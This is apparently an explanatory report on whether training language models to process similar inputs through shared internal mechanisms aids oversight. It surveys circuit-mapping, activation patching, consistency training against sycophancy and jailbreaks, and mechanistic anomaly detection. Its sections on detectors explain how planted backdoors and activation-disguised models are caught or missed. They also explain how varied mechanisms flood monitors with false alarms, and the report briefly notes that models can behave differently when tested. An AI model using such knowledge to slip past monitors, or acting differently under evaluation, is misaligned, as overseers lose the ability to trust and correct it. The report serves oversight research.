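# Training AI models to handle similar inputs with the same internal mechanisms: does it help oversight or hide problems?

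## What it means for a model to treat similar inputs the same way inside

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers set during training, not from rules a programmer writes. Developers can easily check its outputs, but finding out how it produces them is much harder. A network can reach the right answer on two similar inputs through quite different internal mechanisms. Some researchers have tried to train networks to do this less often, hoping to make them easier to explain, monitor and predict. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what "the same mechanism" means and whether anyone can check for it.

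### The parts of a network

The numbers that training sets are the weights, which stay fixed while the network is in use. The numbers that the network computes from a particular input are its activations, and a neuron is a single unit that holds one of them. Layers are the successive stages of the computation. Most current language models are transformers, a design that cuts text into short pieces (tokens) and keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. Attention blocks move information between positions, while MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the effect of one layer as a plain sum:

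new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Because the contributions add up, a researcher can single out one of them and change it while leaving the rest alone.

Single neurons are often poor units to study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Researchers therefore also study directions in activation space, which are particular combinations of many neurons. They often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is a question, from the activations.

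A circuit is the small part of a network that is enough to produce one behaviour. A mechanism is the sequence of internal steps that turns an input into an output, described well enough to predict what changes if someone alters a step. This report is about mechanistic uniformity, the degree to which inputs that should be treated the same way go through the same mechanism, and its opposite, heterogeneity.

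The nearest published measure is "circuit stability", which Sun (2025) defined in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. Sun divides a task into subtasks and, for each one, scores every connection in the network by how much removing it changes performance. The rank correlation between two subtasks' scores is close to 1 if the same connections matter in the same order. Sun tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in how many digits each number had. With a correlation of 0.4 as the threshold for "equivalent", all 64 kinds formed one group, so some shared parts seem to matter for addition in general. At 0.6 they split into about five families, and as the threshold approached 1 every kind stood alone. Uniformity is therefore a matter of degree, and the number of mechanisms someone counts depends on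 the threshold they choose.

A model should use the same mechanism only for inputs that call for the same treatment. In a logical expression built only from "not", "True" and "False", parentheses never change the answer, so a model should handle the expression the same way with or without them. Parentheses can change the answer when the expression also contains "and": "not (False and False)" is true, but "(not False) and False" is false. Sun found that phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, used different circuits for expressions with and without parentheses in both cases. Using different circuits was a fault in the first case, where accuracy fell by 40% after Sun added parentheses, but it was right in the second. A training method that removed all such differences would therefore damage the model.

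### Same output, similar activations, same causal steps

People who call two computations "the same" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Matching outputs are the easiest kind of similarity to check, but they are the weakest evidence that two models use the same internal mechanisms. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an image classifier that reads house-number digits. During one phase of training, a tenth of the images had a small black diamond in the corner and the label "9". Comparing outputs on clean images from before and after that phase did not reveal the change, because the new mechanism only acts when the diamond is present. Their measure, which uses the weights and needs no test images, detected the change. However, it applies only to networks built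 in a modified, more algebraic form, so it can't be used on the models in wide use.

Similar activations are a more demanding standard but still not a decisive one. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the reason exactly for a very simple network, one that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get hidden activations and multiplies those by W₂ to get the output. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

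W₂Q⁻¹ · QW₁x = W₂W₁x

A network's hidden activations can be changed into almost anything without changing its outputs. Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved a categorization task while the hidden activations, when plotted, traced the shape of an elephant. Two networks can also have the same hidden activations and compute different functions, because the next layer processes them differently. But networks that have to tolerate noise in their weights end up with activations that do reflect the task.

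That result compares separate networks. Inside one network the weights are shared, so if two inputs produced identical activations at every position in some layer, everything after that layer would also be identical. In practice the activations are only similar, and a later layer can act on a small difference between them. A match at one layer also doesn't show whether the earlier layers processed the two inputs the same way.

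Mechanistic uniformity means that a network processes two similar inputs through the same causal steps. It computes the same intermediate quantities for both, later parts of the network use those quantities in the same way, and interfering with a step has corresponding effects on both. Training usually rewards something easier to measure than this.

### A model that adds in two ways

Suppose a model adds two single digits by looking up the answer in a stored table, so it gets 7 for 3 + 4 directly. It adds longer numbers column by column, using a separate mechanism. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85.

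The model is right both times, so a test of its answers would find nothing odd. Suppose an inspector studies it only on small sums, finds the table, checks it thoroughly and reports that the model adds by lookup. The report is true of every case the inspector studied, but it is useless for predicting what happens on 47 + 38 if the carrying mechanism breaks, because the model doesn't use the table for that sum. It would answer 75, and the inspector could not have foreseen this error by studying 3 + 4.

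Something like this may happen in real models. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) found that Gemma-2-2B's circuit for adding two one-digit numbers differed from its circuits for all other lengths. They hypothesised that the one-digit circuit retrieves memorised answers, but they inferred this from which attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) mattered and did not show retrieval directly. They also suspected that the circuits for longer numbers use the one-digit circuit as a subroutine, which would make the two routes less separate than in the toy model.

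A model may not divide inputs where a person would expect, either. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), language models use largely independent circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and those circuits still work when a sum involves a carry. Sums with and without a carry apparently share these digit circuits, even though schoolchildren learn them as a hard case and an easy one. Addition and subtraction share much less. Of the 100 most important MLP neurons for each operation, 19% overlapped for the units digit and 9.2% for the tens.

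### How researchers test for a shared mechanism

A natural first step is to check whether a property can be read from the model's activations. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes could predict with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19 whether a sum needed a carry. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since networks can encode properties that play no part in the task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat inferring use from presence as one of the field's recurring errors.

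To find out which mechanisms a model uses, researchers run removal tests, or ablations, in which they delete a component or overwrite its output with an uninformative value and see what changes. In the toy model, removing the carrying unit should turn 85 into 75 without affecting 3 + 4, and removing the table should spoil 3 + 4 without affecting 85. This pattern, in which each removal harms one computation and spares the other, is called a double dissociation and is good evidence of two mechanisms. The result can depend on whether researchers test single neurons or directions in activation space. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports strong double dissociations between directions in networks where a neuron-by-neuron search had found no such separation.

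A swap test, or activation patching, is more precise. The researcher runs the model on one input and stores its activations, then runs it on a second input and replaces one component's output with the stored one. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered value. Sun and colleagues used these swaps, averaged over 1,000 pairs of sums per problem type, to map the circuits in Gemma-2-2B.

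Swapping activations can mislead when the chosen inputs don't separate rival explanations. For example, 42 + 31 = 73 needs no carry. If we insert the supposed "carry" activation from 47 + 38 = 85 and it does represent a carry, the tens column becomes 4 + 3 + 1 and the answer should change to 83. But the answer would also change to 83 if the activation represented "the tens digit is 8". Taking the activation from 19 + 14 = 33 is a better test, because that sum also has a carry but its tens digit is 3. A carry signal would still give 83, while a tens-digit signal would give 33. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes this problem. A carry signal seemed to appear in the middle layers, but in the test pairs the carry was perfectly correlated with the tens digit of the answer, and the effect vanished with randomly chosen pairs.

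Removal tests can also mislead. After researchers delete an attention head, later components can partly make up for the loss, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input. Two inputs could therefore share a mechanism and still show different damage. A component could also look idle only because a backup compensated for its removal. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so the behaviour may also depend on a second mechanism that nobody has mapped. To check whether a model handles rewordings of a request uniformly, they propose a score that equals 1 when interfering with a given component has exactly the same effect on every paraphrase. The score is useful, but it covers only the components that researchers choose to test.

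All of these tests start from a guess about what the steps are. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tried to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first guessing what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply this definition, they make variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the behaviour, then check whether they can use the similarity of activations to distinguish one network's variants from the other network. If they cannot, they call the two networks "congruent".

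One test of congruity used hand-written solutions, so it was known in advance which ones worked alike. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four solutions sorted the list and two counted duplicates, and each had 100 variants, all with accuracy above 96%. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. A second test used a language task, completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Congruity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

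So activations can provide evidence about algorithms when researchers compare whole sets of variants and already know which parts are irrelevant. But this method compares different networks, while uniformity is about how a single network handles different inputs. Sun and Toneva define equivalence relative to a chosen level of description, because they found that leaving the level out led to absurd results. Two circuits built from different parts may run the same algorithm, and whether they count as one mechanism depends on which level of description matters to the overseer.

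### Training for it

The idea of training for this kind of stability goes back at least to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They had noticed that popular methods for explaining a finished model gave erratic results. When they added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit, the model's predicted probability changed by no more than 0.0001, but the explanations changed visibly. The explanation methods caused part of this instability, so an unstable explanation did not prove that the model's internal mechanism was unstable.

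Their remedy was a network that produces its own explanation as part of the calculation. It first describes the input by a few concepts, such as "has a diagonal stroke", and then gives each concept a relevance, which may differ from input to input. In the simplest version, the output is the sum of each concept's strength times its relevance. They required that, close to any given input, the relevances change only in proportion to how much the concepts change, so two nearby inputs with similar concepts must get nearly the same explanation. They could not enforce this directly, so they added a penalty on the gap between how the output responds to small changes in the input and how it would respond if the relevances were fixed. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest setting.

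*Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019), a reply published the next year, describes altered inputs that left the outputs of such models unchanged but changed the explanations a great deal. The instability arose in the stage that turns the input into concepts, because the penalty had stabilized only the later step from concepts to answer.

Later work on large models has related aims but uses other methods. Modularity losses push a network to divide its neurons into groups with few or weak connections between them. Sparsity penalties keep most weights or most activations at zero, so that each computation uses fewer parts of the network. Consistency training makes a model produce the same outputs or activations on related versions of an input. Each method improves a metric that developers can measure, but the 2019 result is a reason to ask whether training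 removed the differences or left them active where the metric doesn't detect them.

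## How varied ordinary models are inside, and what this costs an overseer

Developers usually train language models to predict text and then to give useful answers. That training doesn't directly reward a model for handling similar inputs with the same internal mechanisms. Circuit studies from 2026 suggest that ordinary models often use different mechanisms even within a task people would consider a single skill.

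### One task, several circuits

Much of the evidence comes from the sentence-completion task that Sun and Toneva used. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary", the indirect object. If A stands for the indirect object and B for the giver, the names in the completed sentence follow the order ABBA. If the sentence opens with "When John and Mary" instead, the order is BABA. The answer is the same, and most readers would barely notice the change.

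Earlier researchers typically averaged over many such prompts to find one circuit for the task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of the two name orders and 15 wordings.

Their method works backwards from the answer, starting with the components that directly raise the score of the correct name. If one of these is an attention head, it copied information from an earlier token, for example from "Mary" to the final "to". The method splits what earlier components wrote at those two positions into separate directions and ranks these contributions by how much each increased the head's attention. It then removes them, strongest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions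 become links in the circuit, and the method repeats the procedure for the attention heads that supplied them.

Franco and colleagues compared the circuits for two prompts by dividing the number of links the circuits share by the number that appear in either. If two circuits share 100 links and each has 50 of its own, the similarity is 100/200, or 0.5. A clustering algorithm then grouped the most similar circuits.

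The circuits varied in a different way in each of the three models tested. Those from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, fell into two clean groups, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a research model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that depended on the wording and only slightly on the name order. Gemma-2-2B's circuits separated weakly by name order, but several groups mixed both name orders and different wordings. An overseer therefore can't tell from the task alone which changes to an input will change the mechanism.

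In GPT-2 Small, the same attention head copies the name to the output in both orders but finds it differently in each. For BABA prompts, four earlier heads mark the second name with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal would point to the wrong name in an ABBA prompt, where the head relies on more general signals about sentence structure. The language model's descriptions are only suggestive. The groups became clearer when Franco and colleagues recorded the connections between components and the directions those connections used, as well as the heads involved, so a list of heads alone would have hidden much of the difference.

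### Circuits that blend several mechanisms

If a task involves several mechanisms, a circuit averaged over all its examples may mix them together. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was remembering what is in which box: after reading where a key and a rose have been put, the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They scored each circuit by overwriting everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right answer survived:

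faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline)

The baseline is the score when the whole circuit is overwritten too, so 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 means it contributes nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The two tasks needed different circuits, yet a single circuit found on an even mixture of both scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. About 28% of its links appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A high faithfulness score is therefore not evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

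Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks that changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits worked on each other's examples in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The one-way cases are hard to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may just overlap. Some drops were large, as in Qwen2.5-7B, where the circuit for recalling the first item in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on questions about that position but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

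Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before looking for circuits. For each example, they score how much every connection in the network contributes to the answer. They then group examples with similar scores and find one circuit per group. This separated examples of different tasks perfectly without labels. Within a task, it worked well on the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred: all the indirect-object examples and 87–99% of the box examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. But the number of groups had to be fixed in advance, and on the other pairs the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups. The method can suggest where a mechanism changes, but it misses subtler boundaries.

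Models can use similar circuits for inputs that look different. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten tasks in five models. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", although the two inputs have almost no words in common. They used different circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and to write the same expression out in words. Arithmetic circuits also did poorly on grammar tasks, and grammar circuits did poorly on arithmetic. In these tests, the circuit depended mostly on what the model had to do, as an overseer would want.

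### The clock and the pizza

An older example shows how different two correct solutions can be. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. With 12 hours, 7 + 8 = 3. (Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12.)

Some networks learned an algorithm called the clock, which represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°, which add up to 450°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 90°, the position of 3. To add the angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, since cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b.

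Other networks learned the pizza algorithm, which uses the midpoint of the two points. On a clock face, 7 and 8 add up to 3, as do 1 and 2. Their midpoints lie in opposite directions from the centre, at 7:30 and 1:30. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this one line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the line, as if cutting a pizza into slices. Numbers on opposite sides of the face, such as 4 and 10, have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line and so doesn't identify their sum. The networks get around this by using several circles at once, each with the numbers arranged differently.

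Both algorithms give the right answers, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The researchers could tell them apart because the pizza algorithm's confidence varies with the distance between the two numbers. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could determine which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran several versions in parallel. In those networks, even a complete account of one algorithm would explain only part of each answer.

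### How much a circuit map can show

Sun's count of addition circuits changed with the threshold, and these newer results also depend on the method. Franco and colleagues improved a method that two of them had published a year earlier. On the indirect-object task, the old version found 639 links per circuit in GPT-2 Small and the new one found 154. In Gemma-2-2B, the old version found 7,086 and the new one found 215. The new circuits also depend on the attention threshold, which Franco and colleagues chose by a rule of thumb, and a lower threshold gives larger circuits. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, so it can miss differences that arise there.

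Cut-offs can also create or hide differences. If researchers keep the top 5% of connections, a connection that ranks just inside the cut-off for one kind of input and just outside it for another will count as a difference, even if the model uses it almost equally for both. When Kisako and colleagues kept a fixed 2.5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for writing out an expression could also do some of the calculation. They suspected that this circuit included connections the writing task did not need, because in Qwen3-8B the writing circuit did less well on other tasks once they kept only as many connections as each task required.

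Small overlap between two circuits does not prove that they work independently, because a few shared connections may produce much of the circuits' effect. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describe a further problem, redundancy. Their method splits a network's weights into simple pieces and searches for the few that a chosen set of inputs needs. They warn that when two mechanisms do the same job, the search may find only one, since one is enough to reproduce the output. Rai and colleagues' transfer tests are therefore better evidence of variety than counts of shared connections, although a circuit can also fail to transfer because it was incomplete.

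### What an overseer loses

Overseers can inspect only a small sample of what a model does, so they have to assume that what they learn from the sample holds elsewhere. The case for mechanistic uniformity is that it would make this assumption safer. If a model handled all inputs of a given kind through one mechanism, an explanation checked on a few hundred of them would apply to the rest. When a model uses many mechanisms, the overseer has to check each one separately and may not know how many there are.

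An explanation that holds for one input can fail for another, even when the two look alike. In a small transformer, Vigouroux and Sharkey found a component that was active on the spaces used for indentation in CSS, a language for styling web pages, but not on indentation in Python code. An inspector who had studied only CSS might reasonably have taken it for a general indentation component.

Probes have the same weakness, because they are trained to detect a property from the activations that one kind of input produces. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements and used it to detect when a model was answering questions by a faulty rule. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so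 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe averaged 0.64 in Mistral 7B, with 0.74 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in but only 0.45 on addition. It may have failed partly because a faulty rule for addition isn't much like a misconception, so this is weak evidence that the model represents the same property in different ways.

Varied mechanisms also make behavioural tests less reliable. Suppose one mechanism handles 98% of a model's inputs and forty others handle one input in 2,000 each. A tester who draws 500 inputs at random has a 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%, chance of missing any given rare mechanism, so on average about 31 of the forty will go untested. After release, a million inputs would still use each of them about 500 times. Testing is often harder than this example, because users' inputs often differ from those in a test set and some models behave differently when they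 appear to be under test.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. Attention heads that attend to the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in nearly all of the models, but their positions in the network varied much more. An overseer who has mapped one model can expect to find the same kind of head in a retrained copy, but may have to search for it again.

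### Flagging outputs that arise for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposal that tries to avoid mapping every mechanism. An overseer learns only how a model normally produces an output and flags cases where the model produces it some other way. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect the information it holds internally.

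His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The pictures are identical, so the overseer proceeds as follows:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's weights produce that prediction on the trusted cases. This is the normal reason.
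3. For a new input that leads to the same prediction, test whether the normal reason accounts for it.
4. If it does not, flag the case, so that people can investigate or reject the plan that led to it.

People don't need to understand the explanation, as long as a program can check whether it applies. The method differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model can handle an ordinary input in an abnormal way or an odd input in the normal way. The main difficulty is the second step, finding the explanation. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and thought that finding explanations automatically for a large model might be impossible.

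Practical detectors use rougher substitutes. Most record the model's activations on trusted inputs and flag new inputs whose activations are far from them. Johnston and colleagues tested many such detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They first gave the detectors only easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could flag use of the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

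The results depended heavily on the task. The best detector for each model scored a perfect 1.0 on addition, subtraction and multiplication. On judging a text's sentiment, the average detector was close to guessing, at 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, and the best reached only 0.76 and 0.74. Both models had learned the faulty rule for sentiment, so there was something to detect. An earlier version of the test used only the names "Alice" and "Bob". Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks, so some of the earlier success had come from recognising names rather than the mechanism.

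Some of the detectors estimated how much each attention head affected the answer, but on average they did no better than those that used activations alone. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier report on the same line of work, also describes mechanistic methods that did not consistently beat activation-based ones. Detection improved when the researchers scored whole batches of inputs together.

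*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that gets much better results. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and, after each change, measures the model's loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input. Loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct answer. For the new input, the method treats the model's original answer as correct. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together, so the method flags a new input whose loss moves independently of the losses on the trusted examples.

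They tested this on models with planted backdoors. On BackdoorBench, a standard set of tests for image models, the method scored 0.93 on average across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, and the next best method scored 0.83. On language models, its AUROC was above 0.98 for every backdoor type tested, including in models altered to make their activations look normal. Keenan and colleagues argue that the method works because a backdoor must use weights that ordinary inputs hardly depend on, since it would otherwise damage ordinary performance and get noticed. But a harmless mechanism that is missing from the trusted examples might well look the same.

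### Why many normal mechanisms cause false alarms

An alarm that flags model behavior produced for unusual reasons works best when the model's normal behavior has only a few reasons behind it. In ARC's proposal, the overseer can't be certain that the trusted cases contain no tampering, only that the fraction with tampering is below some small number ε. Any mechanism that accounts for less than ε of the trusted cases could therefore be the tampering, so a cautious overseer has to flag new cases that depend on it.

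Suppose ε is 1% and the overseer monitors two models. The first has two normal mechanisms, which handle 60% and 40% of ordinary inputs. Both are far above 1%, so the overseer accepts them and ordinary inputs raise no alarms. The second model may be just as accurate and safe, but it has one mechanism for 60% of inputs and eighty others for 0.5% each. Any of the eighty could be the tampering, so the overseer has to flag all the inputs they handle, which is 40% of ordinary traffic. If 10,000 ordinary inputs arrive along with 10 real cases of tampering, the overseer gets 4,010 alarms and only one in 401 is real, which makes the alarm close to useless.

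ARC considered this kind of false alarm manageable, because the overseer can reduce ε by checking the trusted cases more carefully. In the invented example, an ε of 0.4% would clear all eighty mechanisms. This takes more work as mechanisms multiply, since ε has to be smaller than the share of the rarest one. Keenan and colleagues made a different adjustment for image models. They averaged an input's correlation with the trusted examples of each class separately and kept the highest average, because the model only needs to handle a normal picture of a dog like the examples in one class. This works when the overseer knows the groups in advance, but the circuit studies found groups that nobody had predicted.

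ARC was more worried about legitimate reasons that are new. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case. If the model later predicts that a clever defence will stop a thief, the diamond stays in the vault for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence as well as tampering. One possible fix is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether the model does nothing or defends the diamond, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe, while a thief has to fool each sensor separately. This fix works only if the model has a common internal step for "the diamond is safe", which is a form of uniformity.

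### When different inputs deserve different mechanisms

Some of the variety in these studies is what a good model should have, as with Sun's parentheses. GPT-2 Small can't use the "second item" cue for ABBA prompts, because the right name comes first. Franco and colleagues also compared two wordings in Pythia-160M, "were working at the store" and "were commuting to the station". The circuits were very similar, but one attention head had an extra role in the second, probably because that sentence contains "to" twice and the model has to work out which one introduces the recipient. A penalty that removed this extra step might make the circuits match but worsen the answers.

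Vigouroux and Sharkey give an even clearer case. Programmers usually follow "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", and a small transformer had learned both. They analyzed the two prompts separately and together, and could match 69 components across the analyses. Of these, 32 served both prompts, 18 only the first and 19 only the second. Some separation is unavoidable because the model has to store two different facts, but it is also useful to an overseer. In a larger transformer, they could delete one completion with almost no effect on other text, which would be harder if both facts used exactly the same parts.

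Separate mechanisms can also limit the damage when one fails. The toy model that adds in two ways would still get 3 + 4 right if its carrying mechanism failed. If it used one mechanism for all sums, a fault there could spoil every answer. An overseer would be more likely to notice such a fault, but it would harm users more until it was fixed.

The hard part of training is telling these useful differences from pointless ones, such as Pythia's sensitivity to some changes of wording. Someone has to decide which inputs the model should handle the same way, which is easy for digits and number words but much harder for the open-ended requests people send to a deployed model.

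## What a uniformity penalty can and cannot force, in theory

Training a model to treat chosen inputs alike means lowering a penalty, which usually measures how far apart the model's outputs or activations are on two of those inputs. This doesn't measure mechanisms directly, so a low penalty supports a conclusion about mechanisms only under certain conditions, which simple algebra can identify.

### The general objective

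Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write consistency training in a general form:

L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is a request, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is a function of the model's outputs or internal states, d is a distance, and E is the average over requests and presentations. For example, if a user asks a question once plainly and once with "I think the answer is B", the penalty measures how differently the model responds.

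The formula leaves developers four choices. The first is the source of variation, such as added opinions, role-play instructions or repeated random samples. The second is what must agree, which could be the answer or the activations in some part of the network. The third is the distance that measures disagreement. The fourth is how to enforce agreement. Developers can add the distance to the training loss, or they can keep only the answers on which several versions agree and train on those. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing the source of variation also changes the threat that the training defends against.

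Two methods for language models show how the choices differ. Both use pairs of prompts. A clean prompt contains only the request, and a wrapped prompt adds a cue that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's preferred option. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the clean prompt, and developers then train it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares residual streams instead:

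ACT loss = average of ‖h(wrapped, current weights) − h(clean, original weights)‖²

The double bars with the 2 mean the sum of squared differences between two lists of numbers. The average covers all layers but only the closing tokens that both prompts share, because training went wrong when Irpan and colleagues compared every position.

### What exact agreement guarantees

Two inputs with identical activations at every position in one layer must produce the same output, although the earlier layers may have reached those activations in different ways. If the residual streams match at every layer, each layer's total contribution must match too, because that contribution is the new stream minus the old one. Even then, an attention head could have collected the same information from different tokens.

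Matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms. Suppose a model gives option B a score of 2 on the clean prompt. On the wrapped prompt, the user's stated preference raises the score to 6 and a later layer subtracts 4. BCT's penalty is zero because both final scores are 2, even though the model reached them differently. If the later layer fails to cancel the preference's effect on some new input, the preference will sway the model's answer.

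Before training a model to match activations, Irpan and colleagues tested what an exact match would achieve. They ran Gemma-2-2B on clean multiple-choice questions, stored its activations and swapped them into runs on wrapped versions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. With swaps at every layer and every prompt position, the model avoided sycophancy (adopting the user's view because the user holds it) 86% of the time, compared with 49% without swaps. Swapping at layer 20 alone raised the rate to only 65%, probably because response tokens attend to the prompt at every layer, including those where nothing was swapped. None of the swaps extended into the response, and Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model attending to the suggestion while it wrote.

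### When the activations only nearly match

Training never reaches an exact match, so the useful question is how much a small difference can matter. A function g has a Lipschitz bound K if, for all inputs a and b,

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ K · ‖a − b‖

If a and b are the activations for two prompts and g is the rest of the model, this means that the outputs differ by at most K times the difference in activations. For multiplication by a matrix, K is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. When one stage follows another, their bounds multiply, so two stages with bounds K₁ and K₂ amplify a difference by at most K₁K₂.

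A transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream, so if its own computation multiplies differences by at most 0.5, the whole layer multiplies them by at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Twenty such layers multiply them by at most 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. Under this bound, an activation difference of 0.01 could become an output difference of about 33.

The problem is worse for standard transformers, because self-attention has no finite K that holds for all inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the design so that a bound exists, and limited it during training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, while an ordinary one reached 39.4%. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

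A bound that large rules nothing out, but it comes from multiplying the worst cases of all the layers, and the model stayed far from those worst cases. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. So a low activation penalty doesn't guarantee similar outputs in a capable transformer, and a huge K isn't evidence that the outputs differ. Finding out whether they do requires measuring the actual amplification.

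The penalty is also an average, so it can be small even if a few pairs are far apart. A mean squared distance of 0.01 allows up to 1% of pairs to have a squared distance of 1 or more, and an overseer who worries about a rare cue may care about those very pairs.

### Giving every input the same answer

A model that answers "B" to every question is perfectly consistent. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves a similar result for image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers. When training pushes an encoder to produce similar lists for two views of a picture and to predict the picture's hidden parts from the visible ones, an encoder that produces the same list for every picture reaches zero loss, the lowest possible value. Researchers call this collapse.

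Adding an accuracy term to the loss prevents the model from collapsing to the same output for every question, as long as the penalty's weight λ isn't too large. On questions with four options, a model that always gives each option 25% has a task loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a penalty of zero. Suppose a model that uses the questions has a task loss of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.02. With λ = 1, its total loss is 0.12, far below 1.39, and the collapsed model has the lower total only when λ exceeds about 64. However, the accuracy term preserves only the distinctions that the training questions test. If none of them depends on whether a request is harmful, the model could lose that distinction without increasing its task loss.

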